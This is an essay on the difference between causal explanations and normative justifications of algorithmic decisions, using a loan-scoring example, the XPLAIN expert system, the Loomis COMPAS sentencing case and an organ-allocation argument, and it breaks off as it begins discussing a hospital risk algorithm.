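# Explaining How a Model Decided and Justifying the Decision

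## Two questions a refused applicant can ask

Banks, employers, courts and public offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, parole or a university place. When a refused applicant asks why, they may want to know what produced the decision or why it was warranted. A causal explanation answers the first question by describing the inputs, computations and procedures that made a difference to the outcome. A justification answers the second by giving reasons in favour of the decision under some norm, such as a law or a principle of fairness. An applicant can have a full answer to either question without having any answer to the other.

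A loan refusal adapted from Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, makes the difference easy to see. An applicant earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has recently defaulted on two debts. The bank feeds these facts to a model, whose output is a number between 0 and 1: the estimated probability that she will fail to repay. Low numbers are good news for her. Her own score breaks down like this:

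| Component | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Average score across the dataset | 0.4 |
| Income of 900 euros | +0.2 |
| Two recent defaults | +0.3 |
| Stable job | −0.1 |
| Her score | 0.8 |

The bank refuses everyone above 0.6, so it refuses her. (In this calculation Tajouri and colleagues leave the threshold as a letter, and the 0.6 comes from another example of theirs. They also label the 0.4 a "base approval score", which must be a slip, since higher scores lead to refusal.)

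The breakdown is useful to her because it shows that the defaults counted most against her, followed by her low income, and that her job helped a little. If she has in fact defaulted only once, she now knows which entry to dispute.

Even if she accepts every figure, she can still ask why old defaults should count against her at all. The bank cannot observe whether she will repay this loan, so it uses her record as a proxy, because similar records went together with non-payment among past borrowers. Tajouri and colleagues imagine an applicant who replies that his defaults came from a short illness, and that having paid everything on time since should count for more. More detail about how the model arrived at 0.3 won't settle whether he is right.

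She can also ask why the threshold is 0.6, since at 0.85 she would have her loan. If p is the probability of default, G is what the bank earns on a loan that is repaid, and L is what it loses on a default, then lending is profitable on average when (1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G/(G + L). A bank that cares only about expected profit should therefore set its threshold at G/(G + L), which is 0.6 only if G is one and a half times L. Lenders usually lose far more on a bad loan than they earn on a good one, so 0.6 is only illustrative. Still, the formula shows that defending any threshold requires weighing the consequences of repayment against those of default. The threshold should be higher if the bank counts the harm that refusal does to people who would have repaid, and lower if it counts the harm that unpayable debt does to borrowers. Old loan records can't settle which harms a bank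 must count, or how heavily, because that depends on what it owes people.

The applicant can also ask why default risk should decide the matter at all, when the bank could have offered her a smaller loan or considered what she needed the money for. Tajouri and colleagues sketch a reply a bank might give: its credit policy protects applicants from financial risks they cannot bear, the threshold balances financial inclusion against responsible lending, and applicants who fall just short can be offered other products or reconsidered later. This justification is weak because it asserts a balance without showing one, but it is still a justification, and it contains almost nothing about how her score came out at 0.8.

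These questions have causal counterparts. The applicant can also ask who chose 0.6, when, and after what discussion. The minutes of a meeting could contain the complete answer. If they showed that a manager copied the number from a competitor, she would know how the threshold came about but not whether it was a good one.

### How a score comes apart into shares

A prediction model and a decision rule together produced the refusal. The prediction model is a function, fitted to past data, that turns facts about a person (the input variables) into a score or probability, which can be accurate or inaccurate. The decision rule is a policy that turns the score into an outcome, here "refuse above 0.6". The deployer, the institution that adopts the model and acts on its outputs, chooses the rule. The decision subject is the person the decision is about.

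The table above is an example of feature attribution, the practice of dividing a model's score among its input variables. Two methods dominate.

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, writes the score as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the model's average output and each other φ is one input variable's share. The shares follow a rule from game theory for splitting a joint cost or gain. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice calls the car first, the ride costs 10 dollars and Bob adds 10 when he joins. If Bob calls first, it costs 15 and Alice adds 5. Each person owes the average of what they add in the two orders, which is 7.50 for Alice and 12.50 for Bob. In SHAP, the passengers are the input variables, here income, defaults and job, and the fare is the gap between this applicant's score and the average score.

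LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many copies of one applicant's data with slight changes, such as a bit more income or one fewer default. It runs the copies through the model and fits a simple formula, usually linear, to the results. Tajouri and colleagues give the formula 0.7 × defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age for one refused applicant. It holds only for applicants similar to that one. As Babic and colleagues put it, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so the coefficients for Steve, whom the bank refused, will differ from Stacey's.

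A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have reversed the outcome, such as a monthly income of at least 1,200 euros and no defaults in the past year.

A SHAP share measures the effect of her record relative to the average one, so it should not be read as a counterfactual. The 0.3 for defaults does not mean that her score would fall to 0.5 without them. Suppose the model is linear, adds 0.2 for each default, and the average applicant has half a default. Her two defaults then get a share of 0.2 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.3, while a clean record would get 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.1. Removing both defaults would therefore lower her score by 0.4, to 0.4, and she would easily qualify for the loan.

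Both methods are post hoc, meaning that they produce their account after the decision. Babic and colleagues hold that a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. They call post hoc accounts rationalisations, because a simple formula that reproduces one output does not show how the complicated model behind it works. If they are right about this, the table gives the applicant a weaker answer to the causal question than its neat sum makes it seem.

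Replacing an opaque model with a simpler one would solve only part of the problem. Tajouri and colleagues give an example of a model that anyone can read: score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults. It doesn't need SHAP or LIME, and the causal question has an exact answer. The applicant can still ask why a default should have a weight of 0.5, or any weight. If eye colour had correlated with default in the old data, the formula could have included a term for it and been just as transparent.

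### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

A refusal based on eye colour would be unjustified because eye colour is no reason to refuse anyone a loan. Philosophers use the term "normative reason" for a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anybody acts on it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give the example of someone deciding whether to buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying for want of a doctor is a reason to give, while the fact that the doctors are on average 179 cm tall is not a reason for either choice. Reasons also differ in strength, so a reason for an action can be outweighed by a stronger reason against it. The applicant with the illness can therefore accept that two defaults are a reason to refuse him but deny that they are a strong enough reason.

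A motivating reason is the consideration that someone in fact acted on. Babic and colleagues stress that it explains the action from the agent's own point of view, whether it is morally good or bad. The two kinds of reason often coincide. For example, a doctor prescribes an antibiotic because the patient has a bacterial infection, and the infection also makes the prescription a good idea.

The two questions can have different answers. A man might give blood because the clinic tests each donation for disease and he wants the test for free. Patients need blood, which is an excellent normative reason to donate, but that need played no part in his decision, so it is a false explanation of why he donated. It is still enough to show that donating was a good thing to do, and his interest in a free test hardly matters to that question.

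The relation between a decision and the reasons for which someone actually made it is called basing. There were good reasons for the man's donation, but he did not base it on them. Likewise, there may be a good case for the 0.6 that the bank manager copied from a competitor, but he never considered that case.

Philosophers disagree about whether good reasons can justify a decision if the decider did not act on them, partly because they disagree about what "justified" means. Knoks and Slavkovik group it with words like "fitting" and "appropriate", which apply primarily to how an agent responds to a situation. On their account, a person who gives to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes, or in order to look good, does not get things right, although the money does as much good as anyone else's. By that standard, the blood donor also falls short. For automated decisions,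 Babic and colleagues take the opposite view, that an effective justification needs only normative reasons. The answer determines whether the bank owes the refused applicant good reasons for refusing her, whatever their source, or the reasons it acted on, which must also be good.

Motivating reasons are part of the account of how a decision came about, but they are easy to mistake for justifications because people state them in the same language ("we did it because it was fair"). *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why". In "Why are planets spherical?" it means "how come?", and the answer comes from physics. In "Why are ball bearings spherical?" it means "what for?", and the answer is the designer's purpose. This distinction covers purposes but not justification, because a designer can have a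 bad purpose, or a good one that the design serves badly. A lender that sets its threshold to keep out people from a poor district can say clearly what the threshold is for, but that purpose doesn't justify it.

Miller also collects evidence that people who ask why P happened nearly always want to know why it happened rather than some alternative Q, which he calls the foil. The applicant may be asking why the bank refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved her neighbour on the same income, or why it refused her this year after lending to her last year. These questions need different causal answers, so a single table of shares can't answer them all. Her two defaults, for example, explain why the bank treated her differently from her neighbour only if he has none. A causal explanation is much more useful when it addresses the right foil, but it doesn't justify the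 decision. She may learn exactly what set her apart from her neighbour and still ask whether that difference should have mattered.

### The distinction in computer science

Computer scientists faced this problem long before banks had neural networks. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that advised physicians on doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug is hard to dose because an effective dose is close to a toxic one. The program could describe its steps in English. For instance, if a patient's blood calcium was above 10, it reported that it set the "factor of reduction" to 0.75.

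In the spring of 1979 William Swartout, then at MIT, had medical students and fellows use the program and ask him questions aloud. Some asked about method, such as how the program calculated a target. Others asked for reasons the program could not give. One asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The trials were informal and he did not formally analyze them, but they show users asking both questions within one consultation.

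Swartout's diagnosis already appeared in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), and he set it out at length in *XPLAIN* (1983). He wrote that programs of this kind can describe what they did but cannot explain why it was reasonable, because the programmer used the knowledge that would show this to write the program but did not include it in the code. He compared them to a cook who can follow a recipe and get a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

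His remedy was to have a second program, XPLAIN, write the first one and keep a record of the work. XPLAIN starts with an abstract goal, "administer digitalis", and breaks it into smaller goals until it reaches operations a computer can carry out. It draws on two stores of knowledge. One holds facts about the heart, for example that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can end in a fatal rhythm. The other holds principles for action, for example that the physician should give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that makes its dangerous effects worse. XPLAIN matches this principle against the facts, finds that low potassium and high calcium both fit, and writes a step of the dosing program for each. When a physician later types "why?" in response to the request for a potassium reading,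 XPLAIN looks up the record of that match and puts it into English.

The answer the physician gets describes causes in the patient's heart, which serve as reasons for lowering the dose. A causal explanation of the program's output would describe which test the program ran and which number it set. So we can't tell which of the two questions someone has answered just because they mention causes. "People with two recent defaults often default again" is likewise a claim about borrowers, and a bank could offer it as part of a justification.

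Even XPLAIN could not justify numerical weights, because it prompted the developer to type them in. Its reply to the physician therefore gives a reason to lower the dose, but no reason to lower it by 25 per cent rather than 10. Nothing shows why the loan threshold should be 0.6 either.

The loan applicant is worse off than Swartout's physicians in one respect. The designers of the digitalis program had reasoned about how it should work, and better record-keeping could preserve that reasoning. The 0.3 weight for two defaults came from a procedure that fitted the model to old loans, and nobody reasoned their way to it. People did decide to build the model, give it those variables and adopt it, and they may have had reasons they could write down. But anyone who wants to justify the weight itself has to make a new case for it.

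Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, credit XPLAIN as one of the first systems to make the distinction. They also describe an "explainability winter" that followed, about two decades from the early 1990s with little new work on explanation, until machine learning revived the subject in the 2010s. They warn that a justification, such as telling users that the best physicians in the country contributed to a system, may well persuade them to rely on it without teaching them anything about where it fails.

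Writers since the AI winter have not used "explanation" and "justification" consistently. Swartout treated a justification as a kind of explanation, one that tells why a system's actions are reasonable. Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, borrows a definition from the computer scientists Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, in which a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it. Mueller and colleagues at one point apply "justification" to an account of why a system reached a particular result in a particular case, which is much closer to what Swartout's old program could already do. Some philosophers use "normative explanation" for an account of what makes an action right or warranted, so they treat as a kind of explanation what other writers contrast with it.

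The choice of labels makes no substantive difference as long as they are used consistently. From here on, "explanation" without an adjective means causal explanation, and "justification" means what those philosophers call normative explanation. A justification can be sound even if nobody considered its reasons at the time or based the decision on them. A bank's truthful report of its own motives is therefore an explanation, however respectable the motives were.

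## Which kind of answer Eric Loomis was owed about his risk score

Eric Loomis, a real defendant, took a complaint much like the fictional loan applicant's to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, with years in prison at stake. The facts of his case come from the court's decision, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said that he only drove it afterwards, and he pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider the shooting at sentencing, and he did so because he found the prosecutors' version more credible.

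Before sentencing, the judge ordered a background report, which included results from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that Northpointe had designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He said that together these suggested an "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Yet the background report included a warning from the state's Department of Corrections that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is, or whether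 an offender goes to prison.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, complaining in part that he could not test the accuracy of the scores because Northpointe treated the method behind them as a trade secret. He had the three scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers someone had entered for him, including 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. According to Northpointe's manual, the scores depend largely on criminal history, with limited use of other facts such as drug use and criminal associates. Neither he nor the judge could see how much any entry counted.

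The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis without dissent. In an earlier case, *Gardner v. Florida*, the United States Supreme Court found that a judge had violated due process by imposing a death sentence based partly on information the defendant had no chance to deny or explain. The Wisconsin justices thought Loomis was better placed because he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, could correct the 21 answers, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores to be wrong.

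The Wisconsin Supreme Court restricted the use of COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges, among other things, that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, largely because the trial judge had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

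Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that her colleagues had not understood the tool. They had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief, even though, she wrote, the court "needed all the help it could get."

### What two complete answers would have contained

A full causal explanation of the score would start with the 21 answers and whatever else staff entered from the interview. It would then give each entry's weight, the group COMPAS compared Loomis with, and how it turned that comparison into a number from 1 to 10. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the trial court did not even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

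The explanation would also have to cover what people did with the tool. The Department of Corrections chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012, the results went into a report for sentencing, and the prosecutor urged the judge to use them. It is harder to tell how the judge used them. At sentencing he listed the risk assessment among his grounds, and later he said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. These statements can both be true, just as someone may take an umbrella because of the forecast and the dark clouds when the clouds alone would have been enough. The later statement shows that the judge had sufficient reasons without the score, but it does not establish the majority's conclusion that he gave the score "little or no weight". Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Whether a judge has followed that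 rule depends on what he based the sentence on, and his own word is almost the only evidence of that.

Justifying the use of the score would require evidence that it predicts reoffending among people like those in Wisconsin's courts. The evidence in 2016 was mixed. A New York study found the accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review in California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that the general scale just reached the conventional standard of 0.70, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, and that the violence scale fell short. Abrahamson cited research in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests did as well as COMPAS.

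Even if the score were accurate, its use in sentencing would still need to be justified. Sentences partly punish past conduct, and a forecast has no bearing on how blameworthy someone is. Using the score also means counting facts about a group against one member of it, which needs a justification too. The Department of Corrections explained that an offender who is young and unemployed, had an early first arrest and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. It expected its staff to disagree with the scores in about 10 per cent of cases, and Northpointe encouraged them in its manual to override a score when they disagreed with it.

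The justices defended COMPAS's use of gender without knowing how it worked. Both sides accepted that the tool took account of gender, but Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the State believed that it scored men and women in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. These two methods would probably have pushed his score in opposite directions. Suppose each step on the ten-point scale holds a tenth of the comparison group. A man's raw score might be higher than 75 per cent of all offenders' scores but only 65 per cent of men's, because men tend to score higher. He would get an 8 if ranked against all offenders and a 7 if ranked against men.

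The justices approved the use of gender because men reoffend more often, so a tool that ignores gender will misclassify both sexes. This is a reasonable argument for adding to men's scores but a poor one for ranking the sexes separately, because a man and a woman who both score 7 would then have different chances of reoffending. A justification can be sound no matter who thinks of it, but it has to fit the rule the institution actually applies, and finding out which rule that is requires a causal inquiry.

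### What each moral ground requires

Philosophers have offered several grounds for a right to reasons, not all of which call for the same kind of answer. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh appeals to informed self-advocacy, roughly a person's ability to look after her own interests when dealing with an institution. She holds that this requires both causal and normative explanations of the institution's rules. Suppose Loomis had been arrested twice, not the 12 times listed. He could have spotted the mistake, but without the weights he could not have shown the judge whether correcting it would make him low risk or change nothing. If every entry was right, he might still object to the rule, perhaps because arrests reflect where the police patrol as well as what people do. To argue that, he would need to know the justification for counting arrests.

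A justification could not do both jobs. A good one would cite the 12 arrests, and Loomis could answer that there were two. But a justification can use reasons that nobody acted on, so the state can replace any reason he refutes, and his sentence never depends on who wins the argument. An institution could prevent this by promising to decide again if the reasons it has given turn out to be bad. A justification would then be a workable basis for an appeal, but it still would not expose a fault in the software, such as a weight entered with the wrong sign, because such a fault is not among anyone's reasons for the decision.

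In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar focuses more on the public than on the defendant. Tools like COMPAS concentrate power. A chief executive at Northpointe who tells the engineers to adopt one definition of fairness over another can affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Lazar argues that people with such power must normally do more than use it for good ends. They must also follow proper procedures and have a right to the power, and the citizens who authorise them must be able to check both. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. When a stranger orders you to pick up litter, neither of you can show that he has any authority, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any.

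He argues that a "mere justification" could not satisfy the public, because it would show at most that a decision was right, not how officials reached it or whether they were entitled to make it. He adds that we may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified. He thinks officials should be able to show, among other things, which rules the system applied, what data it relied on, whether a slight change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible. He calls most of these "normative explanations", but on the definitions used here they are largely causal, since they describe what the system and the people around it did.

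Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, so an explanation does not have to reach Loomis himself. He accepts that officials can sometimes explain themselves in private to the community's representatives. By that standard, Wisconsin fell short regardless of what Loomis knew, because the state's own justices could not find out how the tool worked.

The political theorist Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, is also concerned with public power, but she puts justification first. She wants governments to defend the system as a whole: why it optimises one measure rather than another, how well its developers trained it, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. Citizens can argue about these things without depending on experts, as they would have to if given a technical account of the model. This justification requires many facts about how the system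 affects people, but not an explanation of how it produced an individual score like Loomis's.

Due consideration is a different sort of ground. Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2025) that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about, covering both how they form their beliefs and how they act on them. A judge can fulfil these duties without explaining himself, and if he neglects them, no later answer can make up for it, even an excellent defence of the sentence. An answer can be evidence of proper consideration only if it truthfully reports his reasons for the sentence and those reasons were good. In Loomis's case, the worry is that the judge may have considered a class of offenders rather than Loomis himself.

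A fourth ground is agency. People cannot make plans and act on them for their own reasons if they do not understand the decisions that shape their options. This plausibly gives them a claim to information when the matter is important in their lives and an institution has the information or ought to have it. What they need to know depends on who is deciding. If a doctor recommends surgery after software has read a scan, the patient has to choose, so she needs the reasons for and against the operation, including how reliable such readings are. How the software processed her scan matters much less.

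Loomis had no such choice to make, because the judge had already made it. He could still plan his appeal and his life after release. To plan for life after release, he would have needed to know which changes in his conduct would lower a future score. Since he couldn't undo his criminal history, even a perfect causal explanation would have given him little he could act on.

Pamuk points out that when people can change the inputs, telling them what to change has a drawback. She imagines parents learning from a child protection algorithm that they can keep their child if they move house or enter treatment. This gives them a way to keep their child, but they have to take the advice on authority, and the state gains control over their private lives. To judge whether the demand is fair, they would also need a justification.

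Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base this right on trust. A company cannot tell a customer everything it will do with her data, because later uses are unpredictable. Her consent is therefore incomplete without some assurance that the company deserves her trust, and they argue that its readiness to explain itself afterwards provides this assurance in a way nothing else does. One of their examples is David Hansson, whose Apple Card credit limit in 2019 was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Apple's partner Goldman Sachs denied making decisions based on gender.

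Kim and Routledge think the company should have told her how the system arrived at such different limits, including which features it used. Their argument needs a causal explanation, because a defence of her limit that anyone could have written later is no evidence of how the company treats its customers. But the argument fits Loomis badly, since he was a defendant rather than a customer and the judge did not need his consent to order the report.

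### Taylor's case for turning to outcomes

If most of these grounds require causal facts, and some require the reasons behind a decision, they are hard to defend when nobody can supply those facts or reasons. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) uses this problem to challenge the whole idea of such a right. She begins by saying that people want explanations for the sake of transparency, which lets them check decisions for fairness, protect their autonomy and notice harm to society. To help with any of this, an explanation has to identify difference-makers, factors without which the decision would have gone the other way, and describe them in the right amount of detail.

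A refused mortgage applicant, for example, might learn that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. She then knows what to work on, but not whether the lender counts loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing or merely because it correlates with wealth, which would be less fair. Similarly, YouTube may recommend a conspiracy video because it resembles what someone has watched before. The recommendation looks more like exploitation if YouTube counts similarity because people who watch conspiracy videos are especially likely to binge. Taylor argues that to distinguish such cases, we need to know why a factor makes a difference, which often means knowing the reasons behind the decision.

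Taylor doubts that anyone can provide this. In a complex model, it may be impossible to identify the difference-makers reliably. Even if an ideal observer could do so in principle, that would not help the actual people who need the explanations. The demand for reasons may not make sense either. We ask each other for reasons because we are rational agents, and Taylor thinks asking an automated system to account for itself is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company using the system may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

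Finally, a right to all this information would require banks, hospitals and police forces to disclose far more than anyone ever asked of a bank manager. Taylor, following Vredenburgh, holds that a right exists only if the moral case for it is strong enough to justify the burden of fulfilling it, and here the burden would be very large.

Taylor proposes that we evaluate automated decisions by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist judicial policies, that is enough reason to act, without searching the model for the source. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes can protect fairness and autonomy, and she leaves this for a more developed proposal.

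Her argument is weakest where she treats two kinds of reason as one. She defines a reason explanation as an account of the agent's own motivations, but says of the mortgage case that we want both "the justification and motivation" for the factor that made the difference. Whether it is fair to count loan history is a question about normative reasons. The lender can answer it, and the applicant can dispute the answer, without anyone attributing motives to a model. The model's lack of motives is a problem only for grounds that depend on what a decision was based on, above all due consideration. Even for those grounds, the motives that matter belong to people, such as the officials who adopted COMPAS and the judge who cited it.

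Lazar had already made a related point in response to the objection that people cannot reliably report their true reasons either. He argues that institutions can explain their decisions without looking into anyone's mind, by showing what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they presented and whether they treated like cases alike. He thinks the technology available in 2022, when he was writing, could let them do this for decisions that involve algorithms.

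In the COMPAS case, the obstacle before the court was a trade secret. Northpointe knew how its tool weighed the inputs, and the state could have made disclosure a condition of using the tool in court. Taylor accepts that if a secretive company opened up, it would be reasonable to ask for its reasons again. But if critics stop asking in the meantime, companies benefit from secrecy.

Evidence about outcomes can't replace an explanation for Loomis. Error rates are essential to justifying the tool, but a tool that is accurate on average can still make a serious mistake in one man's file. Error rates are also hard to measure in sentencing, because nobody can find out whether a man sent to prison would have reoffended on probation. Lazar notes that people accept medical treatments nobody can explain partly because clinical trials show whether they work, and partly because doctors and patients usually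 want the same thing. Sentencing has no equivalent of those trials, and the defendant and the state don't usually want the same thing.

Taylor's challenge is much harder to answer when a model is so complex that no method reliably identifies what made the difference to a person's score. An institution could still justify using the model and describe its own procedures, but it might be unable to say anything true and useful about why a particular person scored as he did.

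### Testing the grounds with half an answer

Suppose one state publishes a thorough defence of using COMPAS in sentencing, including a local validation study, but lets Northpointe keep the weights secret. A second state publishes the weights, the comparison group and records of who adopted the tool, but never defends using it.

| Ground | Defence without weights | Weights without defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
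| Self-advocacy | Loomis can attack the policy but can't find a fault in his score | He can find a fault but has no stated case to answer |
| Legitimacy, as Lazar sees it | The public can't check that the tool follows the policy | The public can check much of the procedure |
| Due consideration | Depends on how the judge reasoned | Depends on how the judge reasoned |
| Agency | Enough for a person who is making the choice herself | Enough for planning, if she can change the inputs |
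| Trust | Weak evidence of good conduct | Better evidence, though it matters little to a defendant |

The justification alone is enough only for someone who, like the patient, makes the decision herself. It is nearly enough for Pamuk's citizens, but they also need facts about the system's effects. Self-advocacy requires both an explanation of how the model decided and a justification of the decision, while neither helps with due consideration unless the judge was already reasoning as he should. Loomis was therefore owed the weights as well as a justification for using the score. He did not need a record of every computation, because an expert could have reproduced the score from the weights, the comparison group and his own entries.

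The Wisconsin justices instead required independent grounds for the sentence, which let a justification of the sentence take the place of an explanation of the score. This would have been a reasonable substitute if the score had played no part. But the trial judge said he had used it to corroborate his other findings, and corroboration is worth little unless it comes from a separate source. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered, so to some extent he was checking Loomis's record against itself. Loomis would have needed the weights COMPAS gave to each factor to know how large this overlap was, and so how much the corroboration was worth.

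## The argument from organ allocation that justification is enough

Babic and colleagues would reject the conclusion that Loomis was owed the weights. They argue that a right to a justification is what matters to people subject to automated decisions, and that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient. Their main example is Tom, who is waiting for a kidney during a shortage. An opaque model has put him fairly low in the queue, and he demands to know why.

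They would start their answer with the harms and benefits of moving him up or down relative to other patients. It would cover how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good life he could expect compared with the others. They might also appeal to limits that hold whatever the consequences, such as a rule that race and religion must never count. They could say all this without mentioning the model.

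Their argument runs as follows:

1. SHAP, LIME and similar methods promise Tom the motivating reasons for his place, meaning whatever actually led the system to put him there.
2. They fail to deliver these, because they are only post hoc approximations, and in a model this complex the real reasons are out of reach.
3. They don't provide normative reasons either, since fitting an approximation is a technical process that does not reliably track moral considerations.
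4. Showing Tom that his place is warranted takes normative reasons alone, and this is what he is owed.
5. People can supply normative reasons by examining the patients, the procedure and the resulting queue, without opening the model.
6. Tom therefore has a claim to a justification and not to an explanation.

The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5. If they are true, even a perfect explanation would be irrelevant. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) offers some independent support for step 4 in its claim that someone who asks "why?" because she suspects bias is not just looking for causes but wants a justification in terms of reasons. But "not just" allows that she wants both the causes and a justification, and Babic and colleagues need the stronger claim that the justification is enough.

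They think ordinary moral life supports their view. When a child throws a rock at a window, his parent wants to hear why he thought it was acceptable, not that he bent down and moved his left arm. But the parent is asking what the child was thinking, so a good reason that never occurred to him would not answer the question.

### The appellate judge

Their main analogy comes from American federal courts. A judge hearing an appeal usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and checks whether the trial judge made legal errors serious enough to justify reversing the decision or sending the case back. She reads the reasons he gave and decides whether they are sound. She may suspect that he is too friendly to the police because he used to be a prosecutor, but she does not investigate what actually led him to his decision, and he may not know himself. Babic and colleagues think we should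 review Tom's place in the same way.

The analogy does show that an argument can be sound whatever its author's motives. If a judge has to decide whether the "navigable waters" in a pollution statute include wetlands, evidence about how wetlands connect to rivers is equally good whether or not she cares about wetlands. But the trial judge himself gave the reasons as his grounds for the decision. In Tom's case there is no such opinion to review, and whoever writes the justification may have had no part in placing him.

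Babic and colleagues also concede in a note that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to the appeal. They treat this as an extreme exception, but it is hard to reconcile with their theory. A bribed judge can write a well-reasoned opinion. If only the quality of the stated reasons mattered, the appellate judge could find the opinion sound and ignore the bribe. The bribe matters because the parties were entitled to a judge who decided on the law and the evidence, and whether they had one depends on what produced the decision.

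Two of the three had already noted a rule that fits public bodies better. In a footnote to *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) cite *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a 1943 Supreme Court decision under which a court may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, not on a good reason someone thinks of later. A public office that ranks people with a model is more like an agency than a trial judge. Babic and Cohen also accepted that praising or blaming a person usually requires knowing the reasons that moved them.

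### A second model that argues for the first

Savulescu also defends a stronger claim in a March 2026 paper with a different co-author. They argue that every good reason for wanting transparency is really a reason for wanting justifications, which serve the same purposes at least as well. They imagine a system called Justifiable AI, in which an opaque model makes a recommendation and a second model, trained on the relevant subject matter and on moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument need not match how the first model reached its recommendation. A person then reads the argument and decides whether to accept the recommendation.

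(The proposal sits awkwardly with the views of Babic and colleagues, Savulescu included, who are sceptical of automating justifications. They argue that the facts a model learns from cannot determine which ethical principle to adopt.)

A good argument of this kind identifies the decision's correct-making features, the facts that make it right under the norms that apply. Models usually rely on proxies for these features, so a truthful account of what drove an output can be misleading. For example, Dave, a fictional patient, has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few years, but with mouth ulcers and little appetite, and he sees no point in living if he cannot enjoy the food of his community. His doctor has overlooked this and leans towards chemotherapy. The model recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which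 correlates with his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects. An explanation would mention his ethnicity, and Dave and his doctor might then reject good advice as discriminatory. An argument based on how treatment would affect his enjoyment of food would show the doctor what she had missed.

The example works because Dave has the final say and knows what he values, so he can check the argument himself. Tom has no say in where he is placed, and he can't easily check how he compares with the other patients.

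### What transparency revealed about a hospital algorithm

Savulescu and his co-author also draw on a real case. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial tool that picks out patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. This one calculates a risk score from a year of insurance claims, using data such as age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically flagged patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

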